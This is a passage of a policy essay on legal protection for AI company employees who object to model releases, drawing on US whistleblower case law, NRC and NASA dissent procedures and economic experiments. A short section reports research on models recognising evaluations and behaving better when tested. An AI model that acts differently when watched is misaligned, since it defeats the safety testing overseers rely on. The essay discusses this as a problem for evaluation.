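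A better comparison is with people who do the same task. Mara would be compared with people who run and interpret biological-weapons tests, whatever they think about the future of humanity, because her claim is about a test. The researcher's 10 percent estimate has no such comparison group, because people don't learn to estimate that number through any established task, and there is no record of past catastrophes to show who estimates it well.

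In Field's survey, 78 percent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This helps objectors somewhat, because a company would struggle to show that concern about catastrophe is unreasonable in itself. But an expert could agree with that statement without believing that a particular model has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

### Tests that may miss what a model can do

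A failed safety test is usually more informative than a passed one. If a model gives correct instructions for making a weapon, it clearly has that ability. A model that gives none may still have it, because the testers may have asked badly, a better-equipped user might get more out of it, or the model may have detected the test and behaved differently.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues tested whether models can tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for human judges. Recognising a test does not prove that a model behaves differently because of it. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) warned that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities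 could therefore go undetected before release.

These findings make it more reasonable to doubt a good test result, but they apply to nearly every good result. If an objector could rely on them alone, she could object to almost any release, and the reasonable-grounds standard would no longer separate well-founded objections from others. A judge could avoid this by asking for some sign that the problem affects the model in question. Anders, the outside tester, has such a sign because he found that the model behaves better when it detects a test. Mara has another because the company tested one version and plans to release a different one.

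Government employees have won protection for similar criticisms of safety standards. In *Chambers*, the Federal Circuit cited a 1992 case in which an employment board protected a complaint by a man who designed body armour for soldiers. He said that real anti-personnel mines were far more powerful than the threat level he had been told to design for, and he could name both levels. An AI tester could make the same kind of argument if, say, a company had tested a model with novices who had an hour to use it, when real users would have months.

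### Evidence the objector could not see

Suppose the company had secretly repeated Mara's test on the new version and got the March score again. Her belief would be false, but she would have had no way of knowing. Under *White*, the disinterested observer is assumed to know only the facts "known to and readily ascertainable by the employee", so the agency cannot defeat a reasonable belief with evidence the employee could not have obtained when raising the objection.

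This rule gives developers a reason to share results. If the head of evaluations shows Mara the second test, she has to take it into account before she objects again, but if he only says he has seen something reassuring, a competent tester might still doubt him.

It is less clear what "readily ascertainable" means inside an AI company. Waldon and Wallace lost partly because they had not checked their suspicions against their companies' public disclosures. A tester may have access to a million transcripts of model behaviour, one of which answers her question. She could ask an AI model to search them, but she would have to decide whether to trust its answer. A court should probably expect her to open the log attached to the message she is quoting, which Owen failed to do, but not to search the whole archive.

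The rule also does little for an objector who has too little evidence. White could not show that most colleges shared his criticisms, because he had heard from only some of them. Similarly, if a developer keeps each team's results separate, a tester might know that one test went badly but not whether five others did. The company could not use those five against her, but she would still have to show that the one result justified what she said.

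An objector is safest claiming only what her evidence supports. If she has seen one bad result and nobody will show her the others, it may be reasonable for her to say so, even if it would not be reasonable to say that the model is unsafe.

### Judging with hindsight

A dispute can take years to decide, and by then everyone may know what the model did after its release. The judges in *White* refused to rely on later reports except as evidence of what White could have known in 1992. This protects an objector whose warning turns out to be wrong, but it also prevents her from relying on later events that prove her right. White lost even though the Air Force revised the standards he had criticised and dropped them by 1996, and its own 1995 report found that their benefits were "insignificant" compared with the workload and cost.

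Judges may find the rule hard to follow when the feared event is a disaster. If Mara's model had a 1 percent chance of contributing to an attack in its first year, the year would most likely pass without one. The company's lawyers could then point to a million satisfied users, and Mara might look foolish. But both sides would have predicted a year without an attack, so the judge could learn almost nothing from it about who was right. If an attack did happen, her warning might look more careful than it was.

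### Small chances of enormous harm

Many AI safety objections concern events that are unlikely but could kill thousands of people. The phrase "substantial and specific danger", which Gitau and colleagues want the federal AI bill to use without further conditions, is poorly suited to such objections. In cases about federal employees, the Federal Circuit considers the likelihood and timing of the harm, which affect whether the danger is specific, and its consequences, which affect whether the danger is substantial. A harm that could occur only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify.

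An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Mara thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the extra training changed the test result. Suppose that, if it did, there is a 25 percent chance that the model can now help a novice make a weapon, and that, if it can, there is a 1 percent chance that someone uses it to kill 10,000 people. The chance of an attack is

0.40 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.001

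or one in a thousand. Multiplying by 10,000 deaths gives an expected loss of ten lives, which would easily justify repeating a test. But the court's approach does not multiply probability by harm. The law requires a danger to be both substantial and specific, so a strict judge could call this one substantial and still reject it as too improbable.

Ruth Etzel, a paediatrician and epidemiologist who directed the children's health office at the US Environmental Protection Agency, did not meet this requirement despite her expertise. In 2018 she said on television that the government had no intention of seriously reducing children's exposure to lead, and that children would "continue to be poisoned". In *Etzel*, nobody disputed that lead poisoning was a serious harm, but the court refused to protect her statements because she had criticised the agency's priorities without naming a particular action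 it should take. The ruling does not bind later courts, though it draws on binding decisions.

The judges contrasted Etzel with an engineer in a 1978 Senate report who says a nuclear reactor's cooling system is inadequate. Congress meant to protect that engineer, and he does not have to calculate the probability of a meltdown because he can point to a reactor and a defective part. An AI employee who says her company does not take catastrophe seriously resembles Etzel. The two OpenAI employees who warned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests were closer to the engineer, because they named a safeguard they thought was inadequate.

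An employee who names a missing safeguard can still lose. *Etzel* also cites a prison employee who complained that there was no suicide watch room. He lost because he had not shown a specific and substantial likelihood that anyone would need one. Another employee warned that the government was losing some of its ability to detect nuclear blasts in space, but failed to show that harm was "more than a possibility" at some undefined time. Mara has a better case than either because she can name the model, the outdated test and the release date. A company would still quote both rulings against her and argue that no known person was planning an attack.

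SB 53 may be more generous, because its definition of catastrophic risk requires only a "foreseeable and material risk". But it also requires a "specific and substantial danger", and it does not specify whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough. Legislatures could fix this by adding a sentence that directs courts to consider likelihood and severity together, so that a smaller chance would suffice for a greater harm. They would also need to require some evidence of the likelihood, because otherwise any danger could qualify if someone claimed it would kill enough people.

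### Does the standard fail for AI?

A sceptic could argue that nobody can judge reasonableness in a field without settled practice. The tribunal that rejected the paediatrician's complaint had a national rate of illness to compare with hers, and accountants have published rules. AI testers haven't agreed on how many runs to do, how to draw out a model's abilities or how to estimate the worst risks. If a judge asks what a competent tester could believe, the answer may therefore be almost anything.

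If the judge accepts that answer, the law protects every honest objection and the reasonableness test adds only legal costs. If she wants a narrower answer, she has to prefer one school of experts. She may well prefer the developers' school, because developers employ many of the people who know how these models work. A careful tester could not predict which approach the judge would take, and so might keep quiet.

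Most of these disputes depend on narrower questions than how dangerous AI is. A judge can find out whether anyone repeated Mara's test, whether Owen opened the log, and which model produced the score that Ruth reported. Where experts disagree, courts already have a way to avoid choosing between them. Under the 1957 English case of *Bolam*, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the treatment, even if other doctors would not have given it. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, judges can reject such an opinion if it has no logical basis. A judge could treat an objector the same way, by asking whether some competent testers share her view and whether their reasoning has a logical basis.

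The lack of settled practice may help objectors. If nobody has established how much extra training makes an old safety result unreliable, a company would struggle to show that worrying about six weeks of extra training is unreasonable.

The reply is convincing for objections about a particular test, record or safeguard. The standard should separate reasonable objections of this kind from unreasonable ones if the law asks what an expert "could" believe and someone able to read the logs hears the case. The standard works less well when an objector doubts a favorable test result, because she needs some sign that the test of this model was unreliable, and the developer may control the access she needs to find one.

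Judges have no good way to tell whether an objection is reasonable when it rests mainly on an overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because two honest experts can examine the same model and reach estimates that differ a hundredfold. Lawmakers could leave these objections unprotected, but that would silence some of the people who have thought hardest about the worst outcomes. Or they could require only honesty when someone sends such a warning confidentially to a regulator. The Second Circuit's argument about railway workers supports the second option, since a mistaken report does the company little harm as long as it does not stop the release.

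## Who could settle the technical question fairly?

Mara's dispute raises two questions that most processes answer together. The first is whether a competent tester could have believed that the March result no longer held, which determines whether the company may penalise her. The second is whether the result did still hold, which determines what the company should do with the model. A manager who tells her "we looked into it and you were wrong" has answered only the second question, but her colleagues may conclude that she deserved to be penalised.

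| | Was the objection reasonable? | Was it correct? |
|---|---|---|
| What depends on the answer | Whether the company may penalise the objector | Whether the company should release, retest or restrict the model |
| Relevant evidence | What she knew or could easily have found out | Everything, including tests run after she objected |
| When people need the answer | After a penalty, sometimes years later | Before the release, or soon after it |
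| Main skill | Weighing documents and testimony, with an expert's help | Running and interpreting the test |

The same body doesn't have to settle both the technical question and the dispute over how Mara was treated. A judge can find out what she had read by a certain date but cannot retest a model in nine days. Testers can rerun the test, but they aren't trained to work out why a manager put her on a list of cuts.

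Keeping the questions apart should also make both sides more candid in the technical review. If a finding that Mara was right helped her win a lawsuit, the company's lawyers would have a reason to dispute every detail of it. Mara would have a reason to keep defending a claim she no longer believed if she could lose the job over a finding that she was wrong.

The separation can't be complete, because a technical report may also bear on whether Mara was reasonable. If three experts examine the March test and one agrees with her, that is good evidence that a competent person could share her view.

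### How the NRC reviews dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has a formal programme for staff who think the agency has made a technical mistake. Staff can file a "differing professional opinion" to challenge a position the agency has already adopted, under rules set out in a directive (NRC, 2023). They can challenge a draft through a separate "non-concurrence" process, which is closer to Mara's situation before the release.

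The employee normally talks to her managers first. If that fails, she files a form explaining which position she disputes, why she thinks it is wrong, what could happen if the agency keeps it, and what she would do instead. She may prepare it during working hours. She cannot file anonymously, but a manager can file for her and keep her name from the reviewers.

A panel, normally of three people, then reviews her case. If she has suggested members, the panel normally includes one of them. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and never her supervisor or her supervisor's boss. The members should understand the subject, have no authority over her and, as far as possible, have had no part in the disputed position.

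The panel meets her and writes a short summary of the issues for her to correct and approve. This makes it harder for the panel to answer an easier question than the one she asked. Panel members can interview staff, examine records and consult outside experts, such as scientists at national laboratories. Under the directive, they are to disregard her qualifications and possible motives.

| Step | Target in the 2023 directive |
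|---|---|
| Screening | 10 business days |
| Attempt at an informal settlement | 10 business days |
| Appointment of the panel | 10 business days |
| Panel's report | 75 business days |
| Decision | 30 business days |
| Total | 135 business days, or about six months |
| Filing an appeal | 15 business days after the decision |
| Decision on the appeal | 77 business days |

The panel reviews the dispute independently but only gives advice. The director of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, despite having a stake in the answer. An employee can appeal to the agency's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if her office reports to them. Contractors can file an opinion but cannot appeal.

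While a case is open, only people who need the documents may see them. Once it closes, the employee can ask the agency to publish the file, with her name removed if she wishes. Managers decide what to release and redact.

The NRC already treats the technical question separately from whether anyone has punished her, which the panel does not decide. She can take that complaint to the inspector general, a grievance procedure or the US Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects federal whistleblowers.

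In March 2026 the agency cut its target for these reviews from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff now rank each issue by its importance to safety and check whether the agency has answered it before. Reviewers set aside their other work until they finish. In two trials the agency completed non-concurrences in an average of 7.5 business days, compared with 59 in the past. But two trials are very few, and both concerned drafts.

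The NRC may also find it harder to staff its panels. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that the agency lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59. Many of those who left were senior experts.

### Fear of career damage at the NRC

Few employees have used the programme. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, of which 24 had led to a decision. Staff now use the two processes a total of about ten times a year or less.

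An internal study explains some of the reluctance. The agency released a redacted version in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). In a 1994 survey, 25 percent of respondents thought the climate for using the programme was favourable and 40 percent thought it was not. Some called filing an opinion "suicidal to your career".

The share of NRC staff who said it was safe to speak up rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015. The agency formally forbids reprisals, yet about a third of staff in 2015 believed that using either formal process harmed a person's career, and about half did not know whether it did. About 15 percent would not use the processes, and 82 percent of that group, or about one employee in eight overall, gave fear of negative consequences as the reason.

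There is less evidence of actual reprisals. The study found about five reports in three years. In 2010 the inspector general confirmed that several employees had received lower performance ratings immediately after filing a non-concurrence, but could not show that the filing was the cause. The study concluded that the data did not prove reprisal was pervasive.

The agency withheld the survey answers of people who had filed opinions. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) includes a leaked copy of the missing page. About nine people seem to have answered in 2013. In 2016 every respondent reported some negative consequence, but there may have been only one. Lochbaum, who worked on nuclear safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues that the agency's own surveys show a "chilled work environment". Under the study's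 definition, that requires only a widespread perception that speaking up will bring reprisal.

Lochbaum and the agency may both be right. Many employees may fear reprisals that seldom happen, and employees who do suffer reprisals may be too afraid to report them. An AI developer should not expect a fair panel and a written ban on retaliation to remove the fear. These surveys predate the 2023 directive and the 2026 changes, so they are weak evidence of what staff think of the programme now.

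The other common complaint was slowness. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) collected more than 400 concerns from staff, managers and outsiders, and the agency's records confirmed those about delay. Senior managers still opposed restricting who could file, and preferred to spend less time on minor issues. Harrison also found broad agreement that the NRC would keep the programme even if the programme never changed a decision, because it gives staff a formal answer. That might not comfort Mara much, but a formal answer would at least leave a record of what her company knew before the release.

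### NASA's formal dissent

NASA builds and flies the spacecraft its engineers object to, so it resembles an AI developer more closely than the NRC does. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven astronauts. Foam had damaged its wing at launch, and managers had not pursued engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The investigators recommended an engineering authority independent of the shuttle programme.

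NASA now separates programme authority from technical authority. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, while technical authorities for engineering, safety and health have their own funding and report through a different chain of command. An engineer can accept a decision, disagree but support it anyway, or file a formal dissent.

Under NASA's procedural requirements for space flight programmes (NPR 7120.5), the two sides then write a joint document containing the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. They send it to the next level of both programme and technical management, and notify the level above that. If the matter is urgent, they can present it orally and write it up afterwards. Managers record their decision and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

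The procedure has no outside panel and no fixed time limit. Harrison adds that NASA allows anonymous submissions and has an ombudsman, a neutral official who helps people settle disputes.

A 2006 shuttle launch shows how an organisation can reject an objection without penalising the objector. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded that Discovery was not ready to fly because foam might again break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely. O'Connor kept his post for years, and Scolese later rose to associate administrator.

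Both men were senior officials whose job was to object, so their treatment is weak evidence of how a junior engineer would fare. NASA's procedure is also harder to evaluate than the NRC's. A benchmarking report that Harrison used found that NASA had no measures of the procedure's performance apart from questions in safety culture surveys.

The joint document would still be useful in Mara's dispute. She and the head of evaluations would have to agree on which version the team tested, what the company trained the model on afterwards, and what nobody had checked. They might find that they disagree only about whether training on computer code can change a model's knowledge of biology, which a new test could help answer.

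### Who could do this for AI?

A regulator with its own technical staff could test a disputed model itself. It would need a legal right of access, secure computers and salaries high enough to compete with developers for staff. The UK government has recruited such people to its AI Security Institute, although the institute is not a regulator and does not rule on employees' objections.

Ganz and Koch recommend that every agency receiving AI reports have technical expertise or ready access to it. The places with new AI laws differ in how close they come:

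- **California.** Employees' reports go to the attorney general, and developers' incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 does not require either office to employ AI specialists. Bullock and Arnold warned before the law passed that, by default, there might be no clear chain of command for processing such reports, and proposed a secure state office to receive them.
- **Illinois.** Employees can write to the attorney general or the state emergency management agency. The agency has long employed nuclear safety specialists, so it has experience with technical staff, but it is unclear whether either office has people who can assess an AI test.
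- **European Union.** The European Commission's AI Office employs technology specialists and runs its own whistleblowing channel. The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of experts who are independent of AI developers. They can alert the office to dangerous models and help it to evaluate them.

The EU is therefore the best equipped of the three, though it is unclear how quickly a report reaches someone who can assess it. The EU also largely separates the technical question from the retaliation claim, since the AI Office examines the model while national authorities and courts handle the claim.

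An independent expert panel would be cheaper than a full regulator, because its members could keep their ordinary jobs. A law would have to give the panel access to the model, or developers would have to agree to provide it. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors could do some of the same work, but the developer would choose and pay them.

A court-appointed expert is better suited to decide whether the objection was reasonable. In US federal courts, each side usually hires its own experts, but Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the judge appoint a neutral one. Both sides can question that expert, and the judge decides how they split the cost, so a dismissed tester may not have to pay half.

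Judges seldom use this power. In a survey the Federal Judicial Center published in 1993, only about a fifth of the federal judges who responded had ever appointed an expert. Appointed experts can also be slow. One judge handling thousands of claims over silicone breast implants waited about two years for a panel of four scientists to report on whether the implants caused disease. A wait that long would be tolerable in a dispute over Mara's dismissal, but too long for deciding whether to release the model.

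Mara might also want advice before she objects. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask jointly selected independent experts questions through a secure platform, without revealing confidential information. She could ask how much training on code usually changes the results of biology tests. But the expert could not tell her whether her company's result still held, because she could not send the logs.

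The expert's answer could still affect whether her objection was reasonable. She would have better grounds for her warning if the expert said that such training often changes results, but if the expert said it almost never does, she would have to explain why this model might be different. But to use a favourable answer in court, she would probably have to reveal that she had consulted someone, and the company might then accuse her of leaking. Even a general question can identify a company if few others are running that kind of test.

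### A panel with nine days

Under the NRC's 2023 targets, Mara's release date would pass before the agency appointed a panel. Even the 7.5 business days of its recent trials would be too long, because nine calendar days contain at most seven business days. A panel for AI disputes would therefore have to exist in advance, with members already vetted and bound by confidentiality agreements.

The panel would also need a narrow question, such as whether the March result is still good evidence about the version the company plans to release. Mara and the head of evaluations could write a joint statement of facts in the first two days. The company could spend the next four days rerunning the test while a panel member watched, and the panel could report on day seven. Company leaders would then have two days to decide and give written reasons. If the test takes two weeks, the panel could report only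 that the question remains open, but the leaders would at least know that before deciding on the release.

The panel could mostly solve the problem of secret data by reading the logs on the developer's own computers, as METR's embedded staff do at Anthropic, and taking away only its conclusions. Even the questions in a biological-weapons test might help an attacker, so the panel could write a full report for the company and a regulator cleared to read it, and a short public report stating which version the company tested and whether the result supported the release. Managers decide what to redact at the NRC, but a regulator should settle disputes about redactions in these reports.

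The shortage of independent experts is harder to solve. Many academics receive money or computing power from developers, former employees may still hold shares, and evaluators depend on developers for access. A rival's staff would have the right skills but might want to delay a competitor. A workable rule might exclude anyone who is currently paid by the developer or a direct rival, holds shares in either, or has a contract or job application pending with either. It might also require members to disclose older ties. Mara and the company could each nominate one member, and a regulator could choose the chair.

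The panel could also draw members from a wider group if it divided the work. A biologist at a public health laboratory can judge whether a model's instructions would help a novice, and a statistician can judge whether there were enough trials. Only one member needs to know how extra training changes a model.

The NRC's experience allows a rough estimate of how many people this would take. The agency had about 2,800 employees when NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020) surveyed them, and staff use its formal processes about ten times a year at most. At that rate, five AI developers with 4,000 employees each would receive about 70 objections a year. If three experts spent five days on each, the work would take roughly 1,070 working days, or about five people working full time. AI employees might object far more often because their field is less settled, but even five times as many objections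 would occupy about 25 people. The difficulty would be finding three experts with the right knowledge at a few hours' notice.

### Would panels delay releases?

Developers could object that any such review would slow them down, and the NRC's history supports that objection. Mike King, its executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the agency had been "pretty slow" to resolve disagreements and that many of them were not very important to safety. A few weeks' delay can make a developer lose customers. It can also keep a safer model from replacing an older one.

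But protecting the objector does not require halting the model. The law could forbid the company to dismiss Mara for objecting even if it released the model on the ninth day, while the panel was still working. NASA launched Discovery over two recorded objections. The NRC directive does not automatically suspend a disputed decision either, although senior officials can act at once if an opinion appears to identify an immediate danger.

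If a decision takes effect before the review of an objection ends, the answer may come too late to matter. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, describes a dispute over the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days without it. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then 62, and agency staff filed differing professional opinions against the approvals. A review that took the full 135 business days would have lasted about three times as long as the 62-day permission. A review that met the 2026 target could have finished while the permission was still in force.

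How much a late ruling matters depends on whether the company can undo the release. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company can restrict or withdraw it when the panel sides with Mara, though someone may already have misused it. The company cannot take back weights it has published. A law could reasonably require a short pause before an irreversible release when a serious objection is unresolved. A regulator would have to decide on that pause from the evidence about the model, and Mara's protection from dismissal should not depend on what the regulator decides.

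## Do protections bring out true warnings or invite bad ones?

Critics of whistleblower laws worry that easy protection would produce thousands of worthless reports. A few experts could handle 70 objections a year, but not thousands. Suppose Petra, an engineer at Mara's company, learns that her manager plans to dismiss her for poor work. That evening she reports that a safety test used too few runs, although she has no reason to think it matters. Dismissing her the next week would look like retaliation, so the company may keep her or pay her to leave. Other weak performers then do the same, and the experts take longer to get to Mara's warning. Each report also exposes confidential details to more people and may delay a release while someone investigates.

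Employers' advisers have said for decades that some employees use whistleblower protections to shield themselves. In 2004, two years after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, one adviser told USA Today about poor performers who protected themselves by raising issues with "some merit". Such complaints may still be true, even when the motive is self-protection.

### A laboratory test

Economists have tested the worry in a game. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, had 648 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, play 30 rounds for money. In each round the computer put them into groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander who made no decisions. A round had four steps:

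1. The employer learns whether the employee is a high or a low performer and decides whether to misbehave, which earns the employer 50 points and costs the bystander up to 70.
2. The employee, who knows what the employer did, decides whether to ask for an investigation.
3. The prosecutor sees only whether there is a report and decides whether to investigate. An investigation always reveals the truth, and a guilty employer pays 60 points.
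4. The employer decides whether to dismiss the employee, who would lose a wage of 40 points.

A high performer produces 80 points for the employer, a low performer 30, and a replacement 70. Employers therefore want to replace low performers whether or not they report anything, which puts them in Petra's position.

Some participants played without protection, while others played under a rule that nobody who reported could be dismissed, even if the report was false. This rule represents laws that protect reasonable beliefs, on the assumption that every report looks reasonable from outside. In two other versions, reporters were protected only if the prosecutor investigated, or only if the investigation confirmed the misbehaviour.

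| | No protection | Any report | Report that leads to an investigation | Report that an investigation confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers who report real misbehaviour | 76% | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| High performers who report real misbehaviour | 64% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
| Low performers who report falsely | 23% | 81% | 72% | 19% |
| High performers who report falsely | 14% | 38% | 27% | 5% |
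| Reports that are true | 71% | 58% | 54% | 76% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigate | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |

Protecting every report brought out more true reports and far more false ones. Prosecutors then investigated a smaller share of reports. Employers did not misbehave less, and 38 percent of misbehaviour went undetected, compared with 29 percent without protection.

The prosecutors' payoffs explain part of this. A prosecutor loses 20 points by investigating an innocent employer, 10 by investigating a guilty one and 20 by leaving a guilty one alone. If p is the chance that a report is true, investigating it pays when

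−10p − 20(1 − p) > −20p

which means p must be above two-thirds. Without protection, 71 percent of reports were true, so investigating paid. When any report brought protection, only 58 percent were true, and a prosecutor who cared only about points would have ignored them all.

An earlier draft, *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), called the lenient rules "belief-based" and the strictest "fact-based". It concluded that false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, and that a fact-based rule worked better. The 2020 version is more cautious. When protection required confirmation, false reports fell sharply and 76 percent of reports were true, but prosecutors investigated no more of them than when protection required only an investigation. Prosecutors seem to have distrusted reports because protection existed, even where the reports had become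 more reliable.

*The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier and Promann, 2025) reports a Hamburg experiment in which managers could embezzle money, employees could report them, and an authority investigated every report. Without protection, managers chose to embezzle in 41 percent of their decisions. When employees could report anonymously and could not lose money for it, this fell to 8 percent, even though employees' willingness to report falsely rose from 13 to 54 percent. So protection can deter misbehaviour despite many false reports if someone acts on the true ones.

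Combining the protections also reduced managers' trust in employees. After the reporting stage, managers could entrust money to the employee so that both could profit. They did so 34 percent of the time with anonymity alone, but only 17 percent of the time with both protections. Losing some of that trust may not matter much, because managers cooperated more after an employee had kept quiet about embezzlement.

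### What the game leaves out

Employees in these games know whether the employer misbehaved, so every false report is a lie, like the log Colin altered to delay a release, and not an honest mistake. Mara, by contrast, thinks there is a 40 percent chance that six more weeks of training changed her test result. A fact-based rule does little harm to a truthful player in Hamburg, but it would leave Mara unprotected if she were wrong. On the invented numbers used earlier, she would stay silent under that rule.

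The 2017 draft also tested unreliable investigations, which missed misbehaviour 30 percent of the time. The rate of true reports fell only slightly, from 92 to 86 percent among low performers and from 80 to 76 percent among high performers. But those employees doubted the investigator rather than their own judgement, so the result only weakly supports requiring AI objectors to be right.

Participants in the game also face no penalty for making a false report. In real workplaces, someone who makes one risks being found out and becoming hard to employ, so Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false reports there.

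The worry is also more serious for AI because employers in the game misbehaved in about four rounds out of ten, probably far more often than developers release dangerous models. Suppose 100 employees, with equal numbers of high and low performers, behave as the players did, but only 5 have something real to report. Without protection, the 100 employees would make about 21 reports, of which 3 or 4 would be true. If any report brought protection, they would make about 61, of which 4 or 5 would be true. Investigators would have to read about 40 more reports to find roughly one more real problem.

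Even that could be worthwhile. About 3 percent of the additional reports would be true, and in the earlier example, where a $10 million retest could prevent $1 billion of damage, a check was worth doing whenever the chance of a real problem was above 1 percent. The prosecutors in Hamburg needed a two-thirds chance, so an AI regulator should tolerate many more false alarms than they did, provided it has the staff to check them.

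The game is good evidence that people respond to what they stand to gain from a report, and that protection achieves little if investigators stop listening. It cannot show how many AI employees would lie to keep their jobs, or how well a reasonable-grounds test would catch those who did. The wrongdoer in the game also knows what he has done, whereas the head of evaluations sincerely thinks Mara is mistaken.

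### Who exposes fraud, and at what cost?

Supporters of whistleblower laws often say that whistleblowers uncover 40 percent of fraud. The figure probably comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body that asks its members how the frauds they investigated came to light. In its 2014 survey, just over 40 percent came to light through a tip, but tips also come from customers, suppliers and others. Employees gave 49 percent of the tips, according to the 2017 draft. Employees' tips therefore exposed about a fifth of the frauds in the survey, which covered only detected frauds.

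In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) reached a similar figure using a different method. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to find who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 percent, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC. In healthcare, where the False Claims Act often lets whistleblowers collect part of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent.

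Of the 17 employees who were named, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. This figure is widely quoted, but the sample is small and includes only people who came forward. In 45 percent of the cases, the employee had avoided being identified.

In the same data, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the job protection Congress gave employees in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect, although auditors' share of the frauds exposed rose from 6 to 24 percent after the Act passed. But the data end in 2004, so employees had had little time to learn about the law, and a sample of 216 frauds could easily miss a modest change.

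### When speaking up pays more or costs less

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, conducted a larger study of more than 5,000 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals court decisions made such lawsuits more rewarding in some parts of the United States, and the researchers compared how lawsuits changed there and elsewhere. This comparison makes it less likely that a national trend explains the result.

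After the decisions, the affected courts received 6.9 percent more lawsuits. The Justice Department's investigations lasted 36.5 percent longer, and the shares of lawsuits that it joined and that ended in settlement each rose by about 3 percent. These results suggest that the new lawsuits were not mostly worthless, since the department should have dropped more of them quickly if they were. A backlog could explain the longer investigations, but not why the department joined more cases. Employees were also no less likely to report to the company first.

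The study is good evidence that stronger incentives don't necessarily bring mainly bad claims. But the False Claims Act pays only when a claim recovers money, so Petra would gain nothing from a worthless one. In that respect, the Act resembles the fact-based rule in Hamburg. Job protection that begins as soon as someone makes a report is easier to abuse, and the study did not test it.

More than a third of the employees who filed the lawsuits said that the company had fired them, while 21 percent of cases involved no retaliation. In the decade after filing, whistleblowers had incomes up to 8.6 percent lower than similar colleagues, or about $6,500 a year. Dey and colleagues estimated these incomes from the neighbourhoods where people lived. They put the expected reward at about $140,000, enough to cover the loss for many years. SB 53 and the federal AI bill offer no such reward.

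Workplace safety is closer to AI safety than fraud is, because a worker can report a danger before anyone is hurt. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in state unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After the increases, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely. This implies that at least some of the workers who had kept quiet knew about real hazards.

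Unemployment benefits are useful as a test because workers get them whether or not they have complained, so nobody needs to invent a hazard to qualify. The study therefore shows that fear suppresses true reports, but it doesn't show how many false reports a law would attract if it protected only people who report.

Making complaints riskier seems to suppress true warnings. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* finds that after local immigration enforcement became stricter, safety complaints fell at American workplaces with Hispanic workers, but injuries rose. Many AI engineers also depend on visas, although they have far more money and legal help than most of the workers in that study.

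### Reports inside companies

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), the study mentioned earlier, uses nearly two million internal reports from NAVEX Global, which runs such systems for companies. About 55 percent of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8 percent workplace safety and less than 1 percent accounting. An AI developer that opens a general hotline should expect to sort through many workplace disputes to find a few objections about models.

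In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Stubben and Welch gave figures from an earlier draft. Over three years, firms that used their internal whistleblowing systems more by one standard deviation, a typical gap, had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. They did not have more reports to regulators, which counts against the fear that encouraging complaints sends employees to outsiders.

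But Stubben and Welch could not read the text of the reports, so they could not tell how many were honest. Their figures are also only correlations. They suggest that a high number of internal reports is not in itself a sign of trouble, but they do not show that a hotline prevents trouble.

Companies may also respond to whistleblower protection in less visible ways, such as by lowering wages. *Protected but Punished?* (Cho, Rhee and Kretschmer, 2025) finds that firms with a history of misconduct may do this when protection becomes stronger, and links the decline largely to secrecy terms such as non-disclosure agreements. If AI developers responded in the same way, a law that protected reports but left confidentiality agreements alone could make every employee worse off, including those who never object.

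### Why do most retaliation complaints fail?

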